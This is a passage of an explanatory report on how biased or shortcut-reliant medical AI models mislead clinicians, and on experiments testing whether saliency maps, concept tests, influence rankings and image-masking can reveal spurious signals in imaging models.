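The study used *vignettes*, case descriptions based on real patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure. Pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) can cause this condition, alone or together. According to The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states took part between April 2022 and January 2023. Each read nine vignettes containing symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged whether the patient had each of the three diseases. Two vignettes came without advice, six with a model's predictions, and one with the opinion of a hypothetical colleague.

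Some of the predictions came from a standard model and others from deliberately biased ones. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model, which the team trained to predict age. The team presented its output as a likelihood of pneumonia, so patients aged 80 or over got a high score. A random half of the clinicians also saw heat maps of the areas that had most influenced each prediction.

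Without advice, the clinicians were right in 73% of their assessments. Advice changed that figure by these amounts:

| Advice from | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased models | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Biased advice without heat maps therefore lowered accuracy to about 62%, or roughly one extra mistake in every nine assessments. Fatigue is unlikely to explain the fall, even though the unaided cases came first, because accuracy rose on the later cases with standard advice. If the same effects held in a hospital, biased advice on one assessment in five would cancel the benefit of standard advice on the other four.

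Most of the loss was in specificity. A model that gives everyone over 80 a high pneumonia score would tend to cause false alarms, and the score would look believable because pneumonia is common in old age. A clinician who already knows the patient is 85 then counts age twice, like the radiologist who counted a patient's fall twice.

A fall in accuracy shows that the clinicians' review did not stop the model's errors, but we can't tell from it whether they missed the bias or noticed something odd and followed the advice anyway.

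### What the heat maps changed

Clinicians' loss of accuracy was 2.2 points smaller with heat maps, but the difference was not statistically significant. The bias should have been easy to see in the heat maps, because the age-based model highlighted bones, whose density falls with age, instead of the lungs. The University of Michigan shows one such X-ray, from a patient who did not have pneumonia but whom some clinicians still diagnosed with it. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected participants to see that the model was behaving incorrectly and stop relying on it.

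Jabbour's explanation is that a clinician has to understand both the heat map and what it implies about the model. The map shows which parts of the image influenced the model's prediction, and the clinician must work out what the model used there and whether it is related to the disease. Many real shortcuts would make this harder. For example, a chest drain lies across the lung, so the map from a detector that relied on the drain could look medically sensible.

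Heat maps may also add little when the model is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% on their own, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The last increase was not significant.

### Why one patient's result rarely reveals a shortcut

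A clinician who disagrees with a model often can't find out which of them was right. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), a later experiment on respiratory failure, used diagnoses from several physicians who had reviewed each patient's records afterwards. A doctor on the ward has no such answer to check against. Treatment can make the true diagnosis even harder to establish. If a patient receives antibiotics for pneumonia and diuretics for heart failure and then recovers, the recovery does not show that the antibiotics were unnecessary.

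Even when a doctor learns that the model was wrong, the error looks like any other, because every model misses some cases and the image may not show why it missed this one. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) cites research in which networks predicted patients' race from medical images, although human experts could not see it in them. A doctor cannot detect a model's reliance on such a signal by examining the image more closely.

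A shortcut shows up as a difference in error rates between groups of patients, and measuring that difference takes many patients. Suppose a model normally misses 10% of diseased patients but misses 30% of those X-rayed on a new scanner. A doctor who treats five diseased patients from the new scanner has a 53% chance of seeing at most one missed case, which would not seem unusual. An analyst who compares the two scanners needs about 62 diseased patients from each to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. By then, the model will have missed about 19 patients on the new scanner, 12 more than at its normal rate. If 3% of the people X-rayed have the disease, about 2,100 people will have been X-rayed on that scanner.

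This assumes that the hospital eventually learns every patient's true diagnosis and that the analyst thinks to sort patients by scanner. If she doesn't suspect any particular feature, she can compare error rates across every feature on record, but some differences will appear by chance, so she needs more patients to be confident in any of them. The radiologist who discovered the chest-drain problem could examine a collection of the model's errors together, with the correct label for each film, while a doctor who sees one result at a time has no such collection and no correct labels.

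### Other experiments with wrong advice

People also follow wrong advice from other people. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as AI advice. Wrong advice lowered accuracy under either label. A biased model can still do more harm than a mistaken colleague, because it gives the same bad advice to everyone who uses it.

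Many recent experiments test *large language models*, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models' errors usually do not come from a spurious signal in an image, so the experiments show how clinicians handle wrong advice in general.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. Some worked alone, and the others received GPT-4's output in one of three formats. The researchers kept the model's mistakes in and counted how often a radiologist gave the same wrong diagnosis.

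| Format of the advice | Share who gave the model's wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, ranked and briefly justified | 63–80% |
| A diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the explanation was also correct. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning had the highest overall accuracy, 12.2 percentage points above those working alone, and the researchers argue that the reasoning helped them detect errors. The table supports this only in comparison with the ranked list, because radiologists who saw almost no explanation copied wrong diagnoses about as rarely as those who saw the reasoning. The step-by-step output was also correct more often than the plain output (80% of cases against 75%), which may explain part of its advantage. Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge that such explanations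 can misrepresent how a model reached its decision, so a model that relied on a hospital tag might still produce a convincing explanation based on the lungs.

Clinicians sometimes catch bad advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies et al., 2026) tested a system that answers dermatology questions and cites its sources. Forty-six physicians answered 16 questions each, then saw the system's answer and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a physician had been right and the system was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of the 25 cases where no cited source seemed to support the system, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one did.

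These numbers are small, and the physicians judged for themselves whether a source supported the answer, so the more plausible wrong answers may have seemed better supported and also been more persuasive. Still, the result suggests that review works best when the advice comes with evidence a clinician can check, which a score from an image model usually lacks.

### Training and experience

Clinicians can be misled by AI errors even after training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.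 These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who had unaltered recommendations. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

The course therefore did not prevent the errors. It may have reduced them, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. The trial also had no group working without AI, so the 14 points may partly reflect the loss of helpful advice on three cases, as well as the harm done by wrong advice.

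Clinical experience seems to help more. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* likewise found young pathologists the most vulnerable.

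### Warnings and withheld predictions

Another approach is to hide predictions that are likely to be wrong. In their 2025 experiment, Jabbour and colleagues gave 259 clinicians three respiratory-failure cases without AI, then six with it. For one group, the software withheld some predictions and displayed a message that the model was deferring to the clinician. These are the results for the conditions on which the model was wrong, plus a few correct predictions that the team withheld to imitate an imperfect system:

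| What clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | Unneeded treatments given | Needed treatments missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| The model's predictions | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| A message that the model was deferring | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions removed almost all the extra unneeded treatment, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments than they did without AI. The researchers suggest that some clinicians took the lack of a prediction for a disease to mean that the patient did not have it. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had, but the study was too small to test that difference properly.

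Even this partial success was possible only because the team used the true diagnoses, which a hospital would not have, to decide which predictions to hide. A real system would have to estimate which predictions were doubtful, perhaps from the model's confidence scores, but a model that relies on a shortcut may give its highest scores to wrong predictions.

A warning based on other models had a better result. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six vignettes with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of them deliberately wrong. One group also saw the chatbot's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light rating of its accuracy on each case, based on the average of three language models from different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence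 interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because the physicians saw both cues together, the trial can't show which one helped.

A similar comparison between image models might expose some shortcuts, since D'Amour and colleagues found that models trained on the same data often learn different ones. But if all the models had learned to use the same hospital tag, they would agree, and the comparison would not reveal the problem.

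### From vignettes to real patients

These experiments isolate the effect of advice well because the researchers know the right answer and decide who sees what. But their figures are a poor guide to how often errors would reach patients, because researchers make wrong advice common in order to study it. In both ChatGPT trials, it affected half the cases. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the model's prediction was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 AI-assisted readings (2.3%). Rarer errors do less harm in total, but a clinician who has seen hundreds of correct predictions may check the next one less carefully.

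Clinicians could be easier or harder to mislead in a hospital than in a study. In a hospital they can examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague, and they may take more care when a real person is at risk. But they also work under time pressure. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a rate of automation bias (accepting a system's output despite evidence against it) of about 7% in a pathology experiment. Time pressure did not make it more frequent but seemed to make it more severe, though there were few cases. The participants in the 2023 JAMA study were also younger than average for their profession, which may have made them easier to mislead if the mammography results apply to hospital medicine.

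None of these experiments followed clinicians who used one biased model for months, which would be the closest test of whether they eventually notice a pattern. But giving clinicians a model known to be biased would put real patients at risk. The participants also judged only individual cases, whereas Adebayo and colleagues asked theirs to decide whether the model was fit for use.

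## An experiment on whether explanation methods reveal an unknown signal

Adebayo and colleagues asked whether the engineer in their example, who doesn't suspect that her knee-arthritis model relies on a hospital tag, could catch the defect before any clinician used the model. She can apply a *post hoc explanation* method, which shows what a trained model's predictions depended on, and look for anything odd.

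Explanation methods had some earlier successes, including a well-known example in which one revealed that a classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind them. In other studies, people struggled to find a model's faults from explanations. Adebayo and colleagues noticed that the successes often involved signals the researchers already knew or suspected. They therefore built models whose faults they knew exactly, and measured how much someone who didn't know the faults could learn from the explanations.

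### Models with a planted signal

The team used 12,282 training X-rays of the hands of children from five age groups, 5,778 training X-rays of knees with five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. It added one of three signals to the pictures of a single class: a tag reading "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blur over the background. For example, it added the tag to the hand X-rays of every child in the pre-puberty group, so a network could learn to predict pre-puberty from the tag.

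Planting a signal doesn't guarantee that the network relies on it, so the team measured reliance with a *spurious score*:

S = P( f(x + c) = j, given that f(x) ≠ j ).

Here *x* is an image without the signal, *x* + *c* is the same image with the signal added, *f*(*x*) is the class the model chooses, and *j* is the class that carried the signal in training. Suppose a model places 160 of 200 hand X-rays outside the pre-puberty class. If adding the tag moves 144 of those 160 into pre-puberty, the score is 144/160, or 0.9.

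The researchers called a model spurious if it scored above 0.85 for one of the signals, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every class and all three signals. Models in between belonged to neither group, so the experiment covers only strong reliance. A model with a score of 0.4 would still misclassify many tagged patients, and its explanations would probably show the fault less clearly.

The engineer cannot calculate this score herself, because she would have to know which signal to add.

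### How the explanation methods work

*Feature attribution* produces saliency maps like those in the COVID-19 study. The simplest version scores each pixel by the gradient alone, which is how much the output responds to a tiny change in that pixel. The team also tested three variants. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over 50 copies of the image with random noise added. Integrated Gradients works like the COVID-19 study's method, but uses a single black image as the reference. Guided Backpropagation works backwards through the network like the ordinary gradient calculation, but drops negative contributions along the way.

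*Concept activation* tests whether a model's output for a class depends on something the user names, such as "hospital tag". The user collects pictures that show the concept. The method, called TCAV, then trains a simple linear classifier to separate these pictures from others using the network's internal activity. The classifier's weights form a vector *v* that points towards the concept, and the model's sensitivity to the concept is

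∇f_k(h) · v,

where *h* is the internal activity for a picture and f_k is the output for class *k*. A positive value means that shifting the activity towards the concept raises the output for that class. For the hand X-rays, the team used six anatomical concepts, including the wrist and the finger joints, and a radiologist marked these regions in the images.

*Training-point ranking* looks for the training pictures that mattered most to a prediction. The team used influence functions, which estimate how the loss on a test picture would change if one training picture counted for slightly more:

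I = −∇ℓ(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(train).

The two gradients describe how the loss on each picture responds to the model's parameters, and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. An engineer would check whether the highest-ranked training pictures resemble the test picture for a sensible reason. These estimates can be inaccurate for deep networks, so the team calculated them on simpler linear models that imitated the networks. The linear models' outputs had a correlation of 0.87 with the networks' outputs.

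### Results for the hospital tag

The researchers defined three measures. *Known-signal detection* applies when the engineer looks at pictures that contain the signal. It measures how similar the defective model's explanation is to an ideal one that points only to the signal, so a high value is good.

The *cause-for-concern measure* applies when she has only pictures without the signal. It measures how similar the defective model's explanations are to a normal model's on the same pictures. A high value is bad because the defective model then looks normal.

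The *false alarm measure* compares the normal model's explanations with the defective model's on pictures that contain the signal. If they look alike, the engineer may wrongly reject the normal model. A variant compares the normal model's explanation with the ideal one, which points only to the signal.

For attribution maps, they used a standard index of visual similarity that equals 1 for identical images. They regarded values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. These are some of the results for the tag:

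| Pictures and method | Defective model's map of a tagged picture vs. a tag-only map | Normal model's map of a tagged picture vs. a tag-only map | Defective vs. normal model, untagged pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands, gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| Hands, Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Hands, Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Knees, gradient | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
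| Knees, Guided Backpropagation | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Dogs, gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Dogs, Guided Backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.64 |

A highlighted tag is weak evidence that a model relies on the tag, because a normal model's maps often highlight it too. An engineer who suspects the tag and looks at tagged pictures will usually see it highlighted in a defective model's maps, most clearly with Guided Backpropagation. But with the gradient method on dog photographs, the normal model's maps matched the tag-only map better than the defective model's did (0.76 against 0.71).

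In the last column, 0.37 is weak similarity by the researchers' own scale, so the gradient maps of the two models differed on untagged hands. This difference doesn't help an engineer who has only one model and doesn't know what its maps should look like. Two normal models trained from different random starting points might also produce maps that differ this much, but the published tables don't include that comparison. Guided Backpropagation was best at showing a known tag, but its maps for the defective and normal models were also the most similar on untagged pictures.

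The maps were much worse at showing the blur. Even on blurred hand X-rays, the similarity between the defective model's maps and a map of the blurred area was only 0.13 to 0.21, depending on the method. So an engineer who happened to choose blurred X-rays would probably still miss the signal. Adebayo and colleagues cite a study by Zhou and colleagues that also found attribution methods ineffective for signals people cannot easily see.

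The maps in the COVID-19 study drew attention to an unexpected signal, the position of the patient's shoulders. But shoulders appear in every chest X-ray, so the researchers would have seen them whichever films they picked. Only some knee images contain a tag, and an engineer who examines 20 without one will not see it in the maps.

### Results for concepts and training pictures

TCAV revealed reliance on the tag or the stripes when the researchers tested those concepts, and it didn't falsely flag normal models. It failed to reveal reliance on the blur even when they tested that concept.

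When only the ordinary anatomical concepts were tested, scores showed no statistically significant difference between defective and normal models. This doesn't prove that the scores were the same, but the engineer would have no evidence of a defect to act on. She could learn that a model responds to the wrist without learning that it also responds to a tag.

Some newer versions of the method, such as ACE, look for concepts automatically. ACE cuts pictures into segments and groups similar segments into candidate concepts, so nobody has to name the tag. Adebayo and colleagues checked whether the cutting step would isolate their signals. It separated the tag from its surroundings in only 25% of the examples they tested, and it was ineffective for the stripes and for the blur, which has no outline to cut along.

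Training-point ranking worked when the researchers started from a picture with the signal, because the most influential training pictures then contained the signal more often for the defective model than for the normal one. An engineer who starts from a picture without the signal doesn't get this clue.

The ranking can even be falsely reassuring. A common check of its quality is the share of top-ranked training pictures that belong to the same class as the test picture, and this share rose in the defective models. This makes sense because every tagged training X-ray belongs to the pre-puberty group. If the tag makes those X-rays the most influential, nearly all the top-ranked pictures come from that group, and the model appears to have learned what a pre-puberty hand looks like.

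### Whether people rejected the defective model

The team also ran a study with 200 participants, because similarity scores don't measure what a person would conclude from an explanation. About half had trained a machine learning model before, and 51 described themselves as machine learning researchers or practitioners. The participants assessed models that classified dog breeds.

The team randomly divided the participants into a group that it told about possible spurious signals and a *blinded* group that it did not. They saw a model's predictions with SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, influential training pictures or no explanation, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model for deployment. A rating of 1 meant "definitely not" and 5 meant "definitely". These are the medians:

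| Explanation | Blinded, normal model | Blinded, defective model | Informed, normal model | Informed, defective model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only the informed participants with TCAV rejected the defective model, probably because TCAV can score the suspected signal by name. Informed participants with SmoothGrad had to notice the signal in the maps and decide that it mattered, and their median stayed at the neutral 3. Clinicians in the 2023 vignette study had similar trouble with heat maps that highlighted bones instead of lungs.

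Two of the explanation methods helped the blinded group a little. With SmoothGrad or TCAV, the median rating was 4 for the normal model and 3 for the defective one, compared with 4 for both among participants without explanations. The researchers marked the lower ratings of the defective model as statistically significant. But a 3 is a neutral rating, which would not stop a hospital from installing the model. Showing participants influential training images made them more cautious about the normal model too, so it didn't help them tell the models apart.

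It is uncertain how well this result applies to medicine. The study did not specifically recruit clinicians, and an experienced engineer working with a radiologist might do better than the average participant. The task may also have been easier than a medical one. Most people know that a tag has nothing to do with a dog's breed, but an engineer may not know which parts of a knee X-ray matter.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the experiments with planted signals that explanations can confirm reliance on a visible signal if the user already suspects it. The user must still choose pictures that contain the signal and explain the output for the class linked to it. For example, if the tag predicts pre-puberty, the user may learn nothing from an explanation of why the model did not choose late puberty.

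### A classifier that detects reliance from explanations

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, 2022) reached a more hopeful conclusion. Cardozo and colleagues objected that the measures used by Adebayo and colleagues are hard to interpret and cannot be compared between types of explanation. In one of Cardozo and colleagues' tests, maps of pure noise scored 0.965 on known-signal detection, almost as high as the 1.000 for ideal maps. Adebayo and colleagues had found almost no similarity between random images, so this result may depend on how each team prepared its maps, but it shows that a high score can mean little without a baseline.

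Their alternative is to train a classifier that receives an explanation and predicts whether it came from a defective or a normal model. If the explanations contain no trace of the defect, the classifier can only guess and will be right half the time. They justify this with information theory. With equal numbers of explanations from both kinds of model, the lowest average loss a classifier can reach, in bits, is

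1 − D,

where *D* is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two sets of explanations. *D* is 0 if the two sets have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. Their classifiers often fell short of this ideal, so the team used accuracy as its score.

For each planted signal, the researchers trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind and tested it on explanations from the other 30. The models identified shapes in two artificial datasets, *dSprites* (simple flat shapes) and *3dshapes* (rendered solid objects). The signals were a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe, and noise over the whole image. The table shows how often the classifier was right:

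| Dataset and signal | Heat maps | Influential training pictures | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| dSprites, stripe | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| dSprites, noise | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 3dshapes, square | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| 3dshapes, noise | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.57 |

Every figure is above chance, including those for noise. The classifier also succeeded on pictures that lacked the signal and did not belong to the class linked to it. For the square in 3dshapes, it identified the defective models from heat maps of such pictures with 100% accuracy, although the researchers saw nothing in those maps that would alert a person.

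So the explanations contained more information about the defect than the earlier study suggested, but a person may be unable to use it. The clue may be a slight shift in thousands of pixel scores that only shows up in comparison with maps from many other models. The classifier learned to make that comparison from 140 models labeled by whether they had the defect, whereas the engineer has one model and doesn't know whether it has the defect.

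The engineer could try to train such a classifier herself, but she would need dozens of models she knew to be defective, and to make them she would have to plant a signal. Cardozo and colleagues tested each classifier on new models that relied on the same type of signal as the models it had learned from, so the signal was unknown, in a sense, only to the tested models' users. A classifier trained on models that rely on a corner square may not recognise a model that relies on scanner noise. If the engineer knows to plant the square, she can paste it onto her test pictures and see whether the predictions change, without training a classifier.

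The approach would be more useful if a classifier trained on many kinds of planted signal could detect reliance on a kind absent from its training. Even then, it would have to be very accurate. Suppose 10 of 100 models are defective and the classifier is right 80% of the time on both defective and normal models. It would flag 8 defective models and 18 normal ones. Combining its predictions on many pictures from the same model could reduce the errors, but only if they are largely independent.

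The defective and normal models were also trained on different data, so the classifier may have detected other effects of that difference as well as reliance on the signal.

### Impossibility theorems for feature attribution

The experiments do not show whether a better attribution method would solve the problem. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that a large class of methods cannot guarantee an answer even when the user specifies which feature to check.

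Their results cover methods with two properties. A method is *complete* if the scores of all the features add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output for a set of reference inputs:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₚ = f(x) − average of f over the reference inputs.

A method is *linear* in their sense if, whenever a model adds up separate contributions from each feature, the method gives each feature the score it would get if its contribution were the whole model. Integrated Gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a popular method that averages a feature's contribution over many combinations of the other features. The theorem also covers Expected Gradients, the version of Integrated Gradients used in the COVID-19 study.

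A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose a model's output depends only on the brightness of one pixel in a tag. That brightness is 0.5 in the X-ray, 0 in half the reference images and 1 in the other half. By completeness, the pixel's score is the output at 0.5 minus the average of the outputs at 0 and 1.

| Model | Output at 0 | At 0.4 | At 0.5 | At 0.6 | At 1 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
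| A | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0 |

Models B and C get the same score, but small changes in the pixel affect only C. Models A and B behave identically near the pixel's actual brightness, but their scores differ. A user therefore cannot tell from the score whether the model responds to moderate changes in this pixel.

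Bilodeau and colleagues show that this is possible for any input and any feature under two assumptions. The feature must be able to vary continuously around its current value, and some of the reference values must lie outside the range the user is asking about. The family of possible models must also be rich enough to include models with the behaviour in question near the input and a simple shape, made of straight pieces, elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition. For any test that uses only the attribution scores, it then follows that

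specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Here sensitivity is the probability of detecting that a model depends on the feature, and specificity is the probability of correctly finding that a model does not. Each is measured for the model on which it is lowest. No test based on these scores can guarantee better results than a coin toss, which achieves 0.5 for both. One of the paper's applications is a watermark on an X-ray.

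The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it allows a method to succeed on many real models. It applies to the worst model in a very large family, and training may rarely produce such models, so it doesn't conflict with the finding that Integrated Gradients usually highlighted a known tag.

The researchers trained ten ordinary networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested whether explanation methods could tell if a small change in a feature noticeably altered the output. On the three image datasets, Integrated Gradients, SHAP and three simpler methods all performed close to random guessing. On tables of numbers, the simpler methods sometimes did much better. These experiments changed single pixels by up to 10% of their range, whereas a hospital tag changes many pixels at once by a large amount, so the results provide little evidence about how well a map would show a tag.

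*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports a related impossibility result for much simpler functions, in which one group of correlated features is enough to make ordinary attribution fail. It also proves that scoring groups of features can work where scoring single features fails. The pixels of a tag form a natural group, but the method still has to find that group among all the other groups.

Bilodeau and colleagues suggest changing the feature directly and running the model again. If *L* limits how fast the output can change, *n* random changes of up to δ will detect an effect of size ε with probability of at least

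1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ,

and will never wrongly report an effect. With L = 1, a change of up to 5% in one pixel and an effect of 1%, five runs give a probability of 92%. For ten pixels that may act together, the researchers estimate about 20,000 runs for a probability above 90%. The number grows exponentially with the number of pixels, and the X-rays in Adebayo and colleagues' study had 89,401 each. Direct testing is thus practical for a tag that the engineer suspects, but she can't use it to search the whole image for an arbitrary combination of pixels.

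### Tests of newer explanation methods

Recent work has tested explanations on a larger scale and with real shifts between hospitals. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on the NIH chest X-rays and examined 303,768 decisions per network on films from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of positive predictions were wrong, depending on the network and the site, so there were many errors to detect.

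The researchers measured how strongly each attribution map concentrated on the chest:

E = (share of the attribution inside the chest) ÷ (share of the image that the chest occupies).

A map spread evenly over the image has E = 1. If the maps for wrong findings pointed outside the chest, E would be lower for those findings. For one of the networks, a DenseNet-121, E distinguished correct from wrong findings with an AUROC of 0.48 at the NIH, 0.49 at Stanford and 0.62 in Hanoi. The model's confidence had a higher AUROC at all three sites, from 0.61 to 0.69. Adding E to a confidence-based check set up at the NIH never raised the AUROC by more than about 0.01, and in Hanoi it made the DenseNet's check worse.

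Most wrong findings came with maps as anatomically plausible as those for correct findings, so an engineer who looks for maps that highlight the wrong place could miss a defect. The errors had many causes, though, and the researchers did not plant a signal or measure reliance on one. They also did not test how radiologists would use the maps.

Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) groups similar attribution maps, so an engineer can inspect a few clusters instead of thousands of images. If a model relies on a tag for some patients, their maps may form a separate cluster. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, found that SpRAy struggled with complex features and with data in which very few examples broke the link between signal and label. A model is also most likely to learn a shortcut when that link is very strong.

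*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) is more optimistic. It reviews methods of this kind and demonstrates an extended procedure for finding and correcting spurious behaviour on four medical tasks, with annotations of the spurious concepts it found. Such demonstrations show that a search can find real signals, but not how many it missed. Measuring that requires models with planted signals or some other source of ground truth.

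Other researchers look inside the network with *sparse autoencoders*, additional networks that re-express a model's internal activity as a small number of active features drawn from a large set, in the hope that each feature has a recognisable meaning. In principle, a feature for "hospital tag" could appear without anyone searching for it. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders on language models in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). The autoencoders at first looked promising for finding spurious correlations, but simple methods without them gave similar results. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) considers them more promising when the spurious feature is simple, but still describes detecting spurious correlations as a significant challenge for current methods.

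Some uses of sparse autoencoders also require knowing the signal in advance. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) split the training data by whether a picture contained the spurious signal, then picked the features that were more active in the pictures that did. This can help remove a known signal, but an engineer looking for an unknown one can't split the data this way.

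*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) proposes an automatic search that needs no human labels. It maps how concepts inside an image network influence each other and the output, then looks for concepts that the model relies on for a class but that rarely occur with it. The examples come from two classes of everyday pictures, freight cars and hummingbirds. The method treats a concept as causal if the model relies on it and it often occurs with the class. That rule could fail on the engineer's knee X-rays. If a tag appeared on most of the arthritic knees, the method would treat it as a genuine sign of arthritis, unless she measured how often the two occur together on X-rays from a source where they aren't linked.

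## Tests that remove the disease or measure a suspected signal

An engineer who can't find a hidden signal in a model's explanations can experiment on the images instead. She can delete the part of each image that shows the disease and run the model again. If the model still identifies the diseased patients, it is probably using something else. She needs to know where the disease appears in the image to run this test, but she doesn't have to guess what the other signal is. If she already suspects a signal, such as the patient's age or the image's contrast, she can test for it directly, but the result applies only to that signal.

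### Chest X-rays without the lungs

In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) used 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection. They studied five conditions: pneumonia, pneumothorax, an enlarged heart, partial collapse of a lung, and *effusion* (fluid around the lungs). Published outlines, drawn by another network, marked the lungs on each X-ray.

The team made five versions of the collection. One kept the full films. Two had the lungs blacked out, either along their outline or with a rectangle that covered both lungs and the area between them. The last two showed only the lungs or only the area inside the rectangle. They trained a DenseNet-121 on each version and tested each model on all five.

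Networks trained and tested on films without the rectangle had an AUROC of at least 0.74 for every condition and at least 0.85 for effusion. Some of this performance could come from the patient's age or sex, or from the projection, all of which affect the rest of the film. To see how much, the team fitted simple statistical models to birth year, sex and projection alone, and their AUROCs ranged from 0.60 for pneumonia to 0.77 for an enlarged heart. The networks did better, so the rest of the film contained other useful information.

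The model trained on full films matters most, because it is the kind a hospital would install. The 2024 preprint of *Mask of Truth* gives its results for effusion:

| What the test films showed | AUROC for effusion |
|---|---|
| Everything except the lungs | 0.86 |
| Only the lungs, cut out along their outline | 0.47 |
| Only the rectangle around the lungs | 0.91 |

For all five conditions, this model did better on films without lungs than on films showing only the lungs. The researchers also enlarged the blacked-out area step by step. For most conditions, the largest drop in performance came only when they had hidden most of the film.

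But the result for effusion can be explained without a spurious signal. The fluid collects outside the lungs, so cutting along the lungs' outline can leave it visible in the "no lungs" films and remove it from the "only lungs" films. The team therefore asked a radiology resident with five years' experience to read 75 films, some of them masked. The "no lungs" films contained 35 cases of the five conditions, and the resident found two. One was an enlarged heart, which was still visible with only the lungs removed.

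This suggests that little ordinary evidence of disease remained, though the finding comes from one reader and a few films. A network might also detect real signs of disease that a radiologist would miss.

### Testing a finished model or training a new one

One way to run a masking test is to give masked images to the finished model, which tests what that model relies on. But the model has never processed X-rays with blacked-out regions, so its score may drop because the images are unfamiliar. This may partly explain the AUROC of 0.47 on lungs alone.

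Training a new model on masked images avoids the problem. A high score then shows that the images contain a usable signal outside the masked area, but not that the finished model uses it. This may be enough for a drug company checking whether a dataset is safe to train on, but a hospital deciding whether to install a particular model needs a test of that model.

The mask itself can also reveal whether disease is present. A hole cut along the outline of the lungs still shows their shape, which some diseases change. Sourget and colleagues therefore also used a rectangle, although its size still depends on the size of the lungs.

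### CT scans without the pancreas

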